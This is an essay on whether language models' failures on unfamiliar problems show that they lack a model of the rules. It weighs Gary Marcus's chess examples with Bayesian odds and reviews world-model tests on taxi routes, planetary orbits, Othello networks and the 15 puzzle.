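# Do failures on unfamiliar problems show that language models lack a model of the rules?

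## The argument from failure and how much a failure can show

Language models sometimes do well on familiar problems in a domain and badly on unfamiliar ones governed by the same rules. Many writers conclude that the models never learned the rules. This inference, the argument from failure, appears in debates about chess, arithmetic, planning puzzles and grammar. Its critics answer that a system can learn the rules of a domain and still fail for other reasons.

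The standard example comes from chess. A user asks a language model whether a queen can jump over a knight, and the model says no and correctly explains how both pieces move. It then plays the first moves of a well-known opening correctly, but when the game later reaches an unusual position, it moves its queen through a knight. In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports both the correct answer about the queen and a game in which ChatGPT broke the rule.

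A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts which fragment is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, the training data, by adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. To answer a question, the program predicts one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that models work this way even on mathematics and computer code. The training data of any large model almost certainly contain the rules of chess and many recorded games, so a lack of exposure to chess cannot explain the illegal queen move.

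Researchers call a problem out-of-distribution when it is unlike the problems that are common in the training data. A problem can be new without meeting this condition. The sum 48,213 + 70,964 may appear nowhere in the training data, yet many sums of the same form do. In chess, the board can be in only 20 states after White's first move, as Marcus notes, while the middle of the game allows billions, so a model will meet many positions that no recorded game contains. Most of them still resemble positions from recorded games, with castled kings behind rows of pawns. A board on which White has four knights and a king in the centre is just as legal but resembles very few recorded positions. The difference between these two kinds of new position is one of degree. In *LLMs aren't world models*, yosefk (2025) describes deliberately playing weak moves against a newly released model, because good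 ones would have led into openings that the model had met many times. Putting new numbers into an old question departs less from the training data, since models, as Fodor observes, can learn the form of a question as well as its particular figures.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The instance (the particular problem) obeys the same rules as familiar instances but is unlike the training data.
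2. A system with a model of the rules would succeed on it.
3. The language model fails on such instances systematically.
4. So the language model has no model of the rules.

A model of the rules is an internal structure that represents a domain's states and rules and that the system uses to produce its answers. In chess, it would represent where each piece is, update with every move, and determine which moves are legal.

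The argument is appealing because rules apply uniformly. A knight moves the same way in a famous opening as in a position nobody has ever reached, so a player who knows the rule can apply it without having seen a similar position. Strange positions may well make that player's moves worse, but they should not make them illegal. If a system plays legally in familiar positions and illegally in unfamiliar ones, memory of similar games seems to explain its successes better than knowledge of the rules does.

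In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give this reasoning a general form, which they call the robustness strategy. They illustrate it with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests, which leads the tutor to conclude that the student has learned arithmetic. When the student then scores at chance on other instructors' tests, the tutor suspects cheating, or wonders whether the old tests reused questions that the student had memorised. In their schematic version of the argument, Grzankowski and colleagues conclude only that the failure should lower a tester's confidence in the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains the successes.

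The numbered version above draws a stronger conclusion. Its fourth line follows from the first three, but premise 2 has exceptions. Chess players who know the rules still make illegal moves now and then, when they are short of time or overlook a pin. If we weaken premise 2 to "would usually succeed", the premises make the conclusion more probable but don't guarantee it, and the strength of the argument depends on how much more probable they make it.

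### Marcus's statement of the case

Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable, updatable internal representation of some set of entities. He gives examples from ordinary software, such as a database of addresses, a video game's record of where each character stands, and the board inside a chess program. Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s had such a board, and Stockfish, the leading chess engine, still has one. Marcus describes language models as an attempt to do without world models.

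Marcus argues that a system can play a chess opening without any representation of the board. In the Ruy Lopez, for example, the usual replies to the first moves are also the most common continuations in the training data. By the middle of the game there are too many positions to memorize, and Marcus writes that models often get lost and start to play illegal moves. He gives little weight to the correct answer about the queen, because a system can reproduce the rules as text without using them to choose moves. He also cites o3, an OpenAI reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of steps before answering), which tried to capture with a pinned pawn and would have exposed its own king.

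A second example uses a familiar game with different symbols. Marcus played tic-tac-toe against xAI's Grok 3, with the letters y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves, but Grok missed his three in a row and kept playing.

Marcus also argues from how the systems are built. He says nobody can point to where a language model stores its facts about a person, or to the procedure that updates them. He allows one possible exception, a January 2023 result in which researchers reported finding a representation of the board inside a network for the game Othello.

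In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, another essay from June 2025, Marcus traces the general view, which he calls the training distribution argument, to 1998. It holds that neural networks generalise within the range of data they were trained on and tend to break down outside it. In an experiment he published in 1999, seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the day could not. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, a post from early 2026, he took a new review of reasoning failures by researchers at Caltech and Stanford as further confirmation of his view.

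Fodor also argues that language models pick up superficial heuristics and miss the underlying structure of problems. His evidence includes a study of false-belief tasks, which ask what a character who has missed some event will think. GPT-4 scored zero on two of the five variants and close to 100% on slightly different ones.

Marcus's own cases are weak evidence for premise 3. The premise requires an error rate, but each case covers a single game or a handful, with models from 2025 or earlier, so together they show that the errors happen but not how often. Fodor's example is better on this point because it compares whole sets of closely related items. Still, even a well-measured failure rate doesn't settle how much it should change anyone's view.

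### One failure in numbers

The odds form of Bayes's theorem gives a way to calculate this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* derives it from the axioms of probability. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that even chances make odds of 1 and a probability of 80% makes odds of 4. With two rival hypotheses, the rule is

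odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. The result affects how we should weigh the two hypotheses only through this ratio.

Suppose that a system with a model of the rules would fail on an odd chess position 20% of the time, through slips, and that a system without one would fail 90% of the time. (These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them.) If a language model fails on the position, the likelihood ratio in favour of its lacking a model of the rules is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Someone who initially put the probability that it lacks one at 50% should raise it to about 82%. An initial estimate of 20% should rise to 53%, and one of 10% to 33%.

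So a single failure is moderate evidence that a system lacks the rules. The strength of that evidence depends far more on the 20% chance that a system with the rules fails than on the 90% chance that a system without them does. If a system without the rules failed every time, the ratio would rise only from 4.5 to 5. If a system with the rules failed 2% of the time, the ratio would be 45, and if it failed 60% of the time, the ratio would be 1.5. People who disagree about the argument from failure often agree that the answer was bad and that a system without the rules would have produced it, but disagree about how often a system with the rules would produce it too.

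They also start from different odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a reasonable causal mechanism as one of the grounds for judging a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Marcus's point about the missing databases is a ground of this kind, since it gives him a reason to expect no model of the rules before anyone has played a move. A reader who finds that point weak, because a network might store a board in some form that nobody has yet located, can accept every illegal move he reports and still end up less sure than he is.

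### Ten failures with one cause

Testers usually try more than one position. If each of ten failures multiplied the odds that the system lacks the rules by 4.5, together they would multiply them by 4.5 to the tenth power, or about 3.4 million, which would outweigh almost anyone's starting odds. Multiplying this way is valid only if the results are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely once we know whether the system has the rules.

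Failures on a test often have a common source. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of the well-known trouble language models had counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks called tokens, and "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to a limit of perception. If such a model answered a hundred letter-counting questions wrongly, the same obstacle would explain all hundred errors.

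Suppose there is a 20% chance that the notation of a chess test is so hard for the model to read that it would fail every item even if it had the rules. Then a model with the rules has at least a 0.2 probability of failing all the items, however many there are, while a model without the rules has a probability of at most 1. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5, so no number of failures can raise the odds that the model lacks the rules to more than five times their starting value.

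In practice the ratio stays below even that ceiling. The table gives the likelihood ratio for an unbroken run of failures, assuming that the shared cause, if it operates, makes any system fail every item, and that failures are otherwise independent at the rates of 20% and 90%.

| Failures in a row | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 20% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
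| 2 | 20 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 91 | 41 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 58 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 36 | 2.4 |

The ratio rises and then falls in the last two columns. Even a system without a model of the rules should get about one item in ten right by luck, so a long run with no correct answers begins to suggest that something is wrong with the test.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for other kinds of evidence. In their first example, a laboratory uses a chemical test that is wrong 30% of the time to decide whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. One pot in a hundred comes from a maker whose process makes the test come up positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results and then falls back towards 50%. In their second example, witnesses pick a suspect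 from a police line-up. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect, and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree.

This bears on the word "systematically" in premise 3. Writers who use the argument stress that the failures are not isolated slips, which is a good answer to the charge of bad luck. But a shared cause other than ignorance of the rules can produce systematic failure just as reliably. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the conjunction fallacy, the human tendency to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. People commit it predictably, but psychologists do not conclude that people are incapable of judging such probabilities.

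A defender of the argument can raise the limit on how much failures can show by changing the test. Two tests in different notations, each with an independent 20% risk that the model can't read the notation, allow a combined likelihood ratio of up to 25, which is more than any number of extra items in the first notation could give. A comparison that holds the suspected cause of failure fixed is better still. In Marcus's chess example, the model plays well in the opening but not in the odd position, though the notation is the same in both, so illegible notation is unlikely to explain the failure. Something else that accompanies odd positions still could. They tend to arise late, after a long list of moves, and keeping track of a long list may be hard in itself. A tester can separate the effect of oddness from the effect of length by using strange positions that take only a few moves to reach,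 or familiar ones that take many.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) compares a neural network's performance on nearly identical strings. Lake and Baroni had presented the network in 2023 as "perfectly systematic" in its handling of a small artificial language, but it interpreted some strings correctly and failed on slightly modified versions of them. When two strings are nearly identical, few outside causes can affect only one of them, so the failure is stronger evidence that the network lacks a model of the rules. The network is small and built for a single purpose, so we can infer little about large language models directly from this finding, but the same test design can be used on them.

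### Success, and Gwern's maxim

The same arithmetic applies to successes. Let m be the probability that a system without the rules would succeed anyway, from memory or by luck. A system with the rules succeeds with probability at most 1, so a success multiplies the odds that the system has the rules by at most 1/m. For the third move of the Ruy Lopez, m is close to 1, so a success is almost no evidence of the rules, which is Marcus's complaint. For a legal and sensible move in a position unlike any on record, m might be one in a hundred, and a success could multiply the odds by up to 100.

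Successes can have a shared cause as well. The obvious one is contamination, where the test problems, their answers or close variants are in the training data. If there is a 30% chance that the model could have memorised the whole answer key, a perfect score on any number of items favours the view that it has a model of the rules by a factor of at most 3.3. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the publicly available physics questions correctly but only 26% of freshly generated ones. Leaked answers are not the only problem. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that systems with strong benchmark records struggled with tasks in constructed languages. It also argues that many benchmarks have never been shown to require the ability they are supposed to measure, which means, in the terms used here, that nobody has shown that m is small for them.

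In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern published *GPT-3*, a long account of experiments with OpenAI's model of that name. One of its headings states a well-known maxim: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Sampling means having the model generate text, with some randomness in the choice of each fragment. Gwern argued that GPT-3 might fail because the user had worded the prompt badly, given too few examples or chosen poor settings for the randomness, so the right question is whether any prompt works. Gwern compared this to an IQ test, where a child can hardly get a top score by accident, but a frightened, bored or hostile child can easily get a low one, and no competent psychologist would treat that low score as meaningful.

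Some of GPT-3's failures were poor evidence of missing knowledge, because they disappeared when the prompt or interface changed. GPT-3 had scored below chance on one benchmark about word meanings, and better prompts brought it above 70%. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had looked for its weaknesses through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game running an altered version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions it had failed there, it solved half of them.

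However, the maxim is too strong as a general rule. Anyone who counts a model's success on a test as evidence that it has the rules must also count failure on the same test as evidence that it doesn't. If systems with the rules succeed more often than systems without them, they also fail less often, so a failure lowers the odds that a system has the rules.

A success and a failure can differ in how strongly they count as evidence. With the illustrative failure rates of 20% for a system that has the rules and 90% for one that lacks them, a failure multiplies the odds of absence by 4.5, while a success multiplies the odds of presence by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The gap is wider on a test that a system without the rules passes once in a thousand tries and a system with them passes half the time. There a success multiplies the odds by 500 and a failure by about 2. GPT-3 was often in that situation because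 it was sensitive to wording, and in such cases the maxim is a fair approximation. On a yes-or-no question in plain language, a failure is the stronger evidence. A system without the rules is right half the time and a system with them fails perhaps once in a hundred, so a success multiplies the odds by about 2 and a failure by 50.

Trying many prompts until one works weakens the evidence that a success provides. If a system without the rules has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each try, a tester who tries 20 independent prompts has an 88% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Reporting that success therefore favours the view that the system has the rules by a factor of no more than 1.14. Searching for failures weakens the evidence in the same way. If a system with the rules plays an illegal move in 5% of its games, a critic who looks through 20 games has a 64% chance of finding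 at least one such game, which then favours the view that the system lacks the rules by a factor of at most 1.6. In both cases, the reader needs to know how many attempts were made to find the example.

On the same page, Gwern describes a parity task, where the answer is 0 or 1. GPT-3 gave the two answers almost exactly equal probability no matter how many worked examples the prompt contained, and Gwern read this as showing no trace of learning from the examples. That limited inference is sound. Reading the probabilities directly rules out unlucky sampling as an explanation, and adding examples rules out having too few, so a system that could learn the task from examples probably would not have behaved this way.

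*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more balanced rule, that a single test can neither prove that a system has a capacity nor prove that it lacks one. The rule rests on the distinction between competence (what a system can do because of what it has learned) and performance (what it does on a given occasion). The rule is correct about proof, but it leaves out that some tests give much stronger evidence than others.

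### What else a test puts at risk

At the start of the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem described a general limit on what a failed experiment can show. A scientist can derive a prediction from a hypothesis only by combining it with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the surroundings. When the prediction fails, the scientist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Duhem's conclusion that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed."

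Someone testing a language model on chess assumes that the model can read the notation, that the prompt makes clear that only legal moves are acceptable, that the answer fits within any length limit, and that the scoring program recognises legal moves. An illegal move counts against the combination of these assumptions and the hypothesis that the language model has a model of the rules. The 20% in the calculation above roughly summarises how far the tester trusts the assumptions.

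Duhem's point does not let a defender blame the other assumptions forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also deviated, they tried the same move and postulated a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist and the fault turned out to lie in Newton's theory. In both cases the excuse had consequences that people could check. So does the excuse that the notation was too hard, which implies that the same model will play legally once someone describes the same positions in another way. If it does, the earlier failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks a model of the rules. If it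 does not, the excuse has failed its test, and anyone who keeps it regardless is no longer making what the philosopher Karl Popper called a refutable claim.

The argument also assumes an answer to what a system must have inside it to count as having the rules, and no change to the test will settle that. Marcus's standard is the board inside a chess program, which never loses track of a piece. A system that met this standard might play an illegal move 1% of the time, through some fault in reading the prompt, so a single failure would multiply the odds that a system lacks a model of the rules by as much as 90. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a reply to an earlier round of Marcus's argument, says that people don't have world models of that sort either. They have messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. A system with a model of the rules in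 this looser sense might fail on 40% of odd positions, and one failure would multiply the odds by 2.25. Failure is therefore much stronger evidence under the strict standard, but it would show only that the system lacks a perfect internal chessboard. The system could still have a patchy one that it uses for most of its moves.

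## What counts as having a model of the rules, and how to test for one

An illegal queen move can come from any of four faults, and someone who says a system lacks a model of the rules may mean any of them. Each fault should produce different results on unfamiliar problems.

The boldest claim is that nothing inside the system tracks the domain. If this were true of a chess-playing language model, it would have no record of where the pieces stand, only associations between sequences of moves and the moves that tend to follow. It should play better the more a game resembles those in its training data. In a very unusual position, it could rely only on general patterns from that data, and its moves would be legal about as often as those patterns happened to fit the position.

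A model of the rules may instead be incomplete. Suppose a chess-playing system tracks the pieces but not whether the king has already moved, which helps decide whether castling is legal. It would play legally in very strange positions as long as castling did not come up, but it would sometimes castle illegally in ordinary ones. Its errors would depend on whether the missing information mattered in a position, however strange or ordinary that position was.

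An inconsistent model of the rules gives different results for the same state. In chess, two orders of moves often lead to the same position, and a system with an inconsistent model might allow a bishop move after one order but not the other. On unfamiliar problems, its answers should change with how the position was reached or how the tester describes it.

Finally, a system may have a good model and not use it on a particular problem. Its answer might come from another internal process, such as one that continues a familiar-looking string of moves. A different prompt might then get the system to use the model and avoid the failure, and a researcher who inspected the system while it erred would find the correct position represented inside it. Such a system doesn't count as having a model of the rules for that problem, because it doesn't use one to produce the answer, but it has already learned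 what it needs.

A single wrong answer could come from any of the four faults. Telling them apart requires either comparing the model's answers to carefully chosen problems or finding evidence from inside the model.

### Rules as a finite automaton

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, made the question precise for any domain that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of moves, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and move. Illegal moves lead to a "reject" state that no later move can leave, so a sequence of moves is legal if it doesn't end there.

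A simple example is a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. A counter starts on square 1 and moves one square left (L) or right (R) at a time. Moving left from square 1 or right from square 5 is illegal. The sequence RRL is legal and leaves the counter on square 2, while RRLLL is illegal because its last move goes left from square 1. Suppose a system is given many legal sequences but never the corridor itself. Vafa and colleagues would say it has recovered the automaton (here, the corridor and its rules) if, after every legal sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the automaton allows.

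The obvious test is to check whether the system's next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a system which always allows exactly the legal next moves has recovered the automaton, since longer continuations are built one move at a time. But a system can get nearly every next move right and still be far from recovering the automaton. Squares 2, 3 and 4 all permit both L and R, so a system that treated them as one square would usually pass. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which the players keep dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

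A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s suggests a better test. Two sequences are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. In the corridor, R and RRL are equivalent because both end on square 2. R and RR are not, because LL is legal after RR but not after R. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of rules if and only if the sequences fall into a finite number of equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class, so equivalent sequences lead to the same state.

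A system that has recovered the rules must therefore meet two requirements. The first, which Vafa and colleagues call sequence compression, is that it allow the same continuations after any two sequences that reach the same state. The second, sequence distinction, applies when two sequences reach different states of the smallest automaton. At least one continuation is then legal after only one of them, and the system must treat that continuation differently after the two sequences. Because the random Connect Four program treats all histories alike, it passes every compression test and fails every distinction test.

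The tests also bear on the four faults. A compression failure is a direct sign of inconsistency. A distinction failure shows that the system's behaviour doesn't reflect some difference between states, either because the system has no record of the difference or because it doesn't use that record.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on directions through Manhattan and then applied these tests to them. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and the turns between them as compass directions, and none of the transformers had access to the map. One was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a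 third on random walks.

All three networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time when given pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a valid way to reach the destination.

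| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression score | Share of true distinctions found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

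The shortest-route training data contained about 41 symbols per route, so at a 1% detour rate only about a third of routes would include any detour. About a third of the routes failed at that rate, which suggests that the network usually couldn't recover from even one detour.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. The map for the random-walk network contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a check, they corrupted correct routes at the same error rate and drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes by a system with the right map.

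The scoring makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. A network trained on shortest routes learns which turns drivers are likely to take, so it may give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below the 1% that the researchers required to count it as allowed. The distinction test can then wrongly count this as a failure to learn the streets. The detour test doesn't have this problem because it accepts any valid route, yet the performance of the two networks trained on efficient routes still collapsed on it.

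The compression test is also very strict. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations and counted a single disagreement as failure. If each continuation had 50 turns, a network that was inconsistent on one turn in 2,000 would score about 0.47, close to the random-walk network's 0.50. That network's fault is inconsistency, which may be slight. It distinguished locations almost perfectly and handled detours until they replaced more than half its turns.

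The same caution applies to the experiment on large language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. For the compression test, the researchers gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether each of five further statements was possible. A system that misjudged each statement independently 16% of the time would get the same score. The score shows that GPT-4 was unreliable on these questions, but not that it had no representation of who could sit where.

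### Planets without Newton's law

A planet's position varies continuously, so a finite automaton cannot describe it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore used a different method in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of the planets' positions at regular intervals. The network predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then asked whether it had found Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

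They tested how the network learns something new by training it a little further on a few examples of a quantity that depends on the state of the system, then studying how it predicted the rest. A network that already represents masses, distances and velocities should extend the examples in line with the physics. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the others poorly. They also ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's force predictions, using five samples of simulated systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × mass)) and did not depend on distance. When they based the predictions on the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

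The researchers largely controlled for the possibility that the network failed because it could not learn a planet's mass from positions, since that mass barely affects the planet's orbit. They rescaled the forces in our solar system to remove the effect of mass, and in the larger test they gave the network two true forces from every system. They concluded that the network relied on piecemeal heuristics, simple rules of thumb that work in some cases but not others.

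Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more related than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates only roughly from the trained network, and without accurate positions a network cannot compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

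They then trained smaller transformers on simplified orbits, supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding some noise during training. When given the last 100 positions, the network encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. When given only the last two, it encoded the force more accurately than the ellipse. Newton's law determines the next position from the last two, so a network given only those two gains little from encoding the shape of the whole orbit. The networks given more positions also made better predictions.

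Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and he would have failed a test on forces too. The 2025 result is good evidence that the network had not found Newton's law, but a system can have Kepler's model without having Newton's. Similar caution applies to a smaller experiment in which Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the models may have had Newton's law and failed to recognise that it applied.

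### Reading the board inside an Othello network

All these tests rely on a system's outputs. The best-known attempt to look inside a system uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so it takes some calculation to work out from a list of moves who owns each square.

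In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves. It learned to make legal moves almost always. To find out whether it tracked the board, they examined its activations, the long lists of numbers a transformer computes at each layer as it processes its input. They recorded the activations during many games, along with the true contents of each square, and trained a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the contents from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain information about the board.

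A linear probe only adds up the activations with fixed weights, so it can find information only if it is stored in a simple form. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used one that turned 512 activations into three scores for each square. In the original study, linear probes misread more than 20% of squares, while a slightly more complex probe got the error below 5% in the deeper layers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that the network, which plays both sides in turn, records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels instead of black and white, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer on. When a probe finds nothing, the researcher may therefore only have guessed wrongly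 how the network stores the information.

Probes can also mislead in the other direction, because a powerful probe may learn to work out the board for itself. One control is to run the same probe on an untrained network. In the taxi experiment, a probe identified the current intersection in over 90% of cases from the trained networks but in only 10% from an untrained one. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes another control, used by Charles Jin of MIT. Jin trained a model on programs that steer a simple robot, and a probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's activations. When Jin changed what the instructions meant, the probe could not adapt to the new meanings, which suggests that the model had been tracking the robot and that the probe was not working out the position and direction for itself.

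Even an accurate probe doesn't show that a network uses what the probe finds. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations in the middle of a game to match a different board, such as one on which a particular disc belonged to the other player. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by pushing the activations in the direction that their linear probe had identified. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats these interventions as confirmation that the represented board is a cause of the network's moves. They are strong evidence that the network has an internal board and uses it. Marcus allowed this result as a possible exception, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support for it from a wider range of models, including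 Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

A network's internal model of the board can be poor, though. Li and colleagues trained one network on random legal games and another on championship games. Both did well on probes and at predicting legal moves. On the compression test of Vafa and colleagues, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 and the championship network scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with another legal move, the first network still completed 97% of its games legally, while the second completed only 5%. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so the championship games gave the second network little experience of the positions that follow bad moves. A researcher who used only probes and next-move tests would have judged the two networks about equally good.

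### Whether enough heuristics make a model

Later work examined how Othello networks calculate the state of the board. The 2024 forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that the network uses many small, local rules rather than one general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. A single neuron (one of the units that make up a layer) responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule doesn't check who owned those discs before the move. It is often right, since the new disc has probably trapped the ones beside it, but when it is wrong, other neurons have to outweigh it.

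Singh and colleagues tried to find such rules automatically. In the fifth layer, short combinations of conditions on the board described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. To check that these neurons worked as described, they switched off the ones that responded to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain square a legal move. On the outer squares of the board, the probability of the legal move fell to less than 1% of its previous value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. So the neurons do work as described, but in most positions the network still found the move by other means.

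A collection of local rules can completely describe the rules of a domain, which is one reason to disagree with critics who take findings like these as proof that the network has no real model. An Othello board has only 64 squares and eight directions, so someone could in principle list every pattern that makes a move legal, and a program that worked through the list would never make a mistake. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best solution available to a network of this design, which has to calculate in a fixed number of layers. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, another forum post, argues that networks generalise by combining learned heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

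Behavioural tests support this defence. The transformer trained on random Othello games, the type of network in which researchers found the local rules, passed the compression and distinction tests almost perfectly. However it works inside, it treats game histories almost exactly as the rules require. If a model of the rules is an internal structure that tracks the states and determines the answers, this network has one, built out of heuristics. Requiring a single compact procedure as well would go beyond the definition of a finite automaton.

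The compact procedure would still have advantages. A general rule for trapping discs applies to every square and would work on a larger board, while a rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't help with a pattern elsewhere. A network has to learn each local rule from examples, so a model made of heuristics is likely to have gaps where the training data were thin. It won't necessarily do worse on unfamiliar problems in general, because a strange position may consist entirely of familiar local patterns. Researchers can also investigate whether chess networks use heuristics or something more systematic. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a leading chess engine represents its own likely future moves.

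There is also evidence that a network can recover enough of the board to choose a legal move while losing some of the rest. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to make legal Othello moves, then trained it further to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the true one. Even so, its training on moves had taught it a good deal about the board. On a new task, deciding which colour had more discs, a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

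### Learning that is partly rule-like

A language model can follow a puzzle's rules on almost every new board and still break them on a few, as a small experiment from September 2026 shows. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The training data were a million random boards, each followed by a fixed algorithm's solution. The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards, which it could not have memorised because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability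 of more than 97%.

Bhatia attributes the failure to these boards being extreme outliers. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had seen almost no solutions that began there. This is true of starting boards, but every solution in the training data *ends* with a board one move from solved, and then a solved one. The model handles such boards well when it reaches them after a long series of moves but fails when they come first. This is therefore a compression failure as Vafa and colleagues defined it, in which two histories lead to the same state and the system continues them differently.

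The model makes long runs of legal moves, often dozens at a time, on boards it has never seen. It could hardly do this without tracking the grid in some way, though its failures on the easy boards alone would suggest that it had never learned which tiles can move. Either its tracking fails from some starting points, or it tracks the grid correctly but chooses moves by a habit that suits scrambled boards. A probe that read the position of the empty square during a failure could help decide between these explanations.

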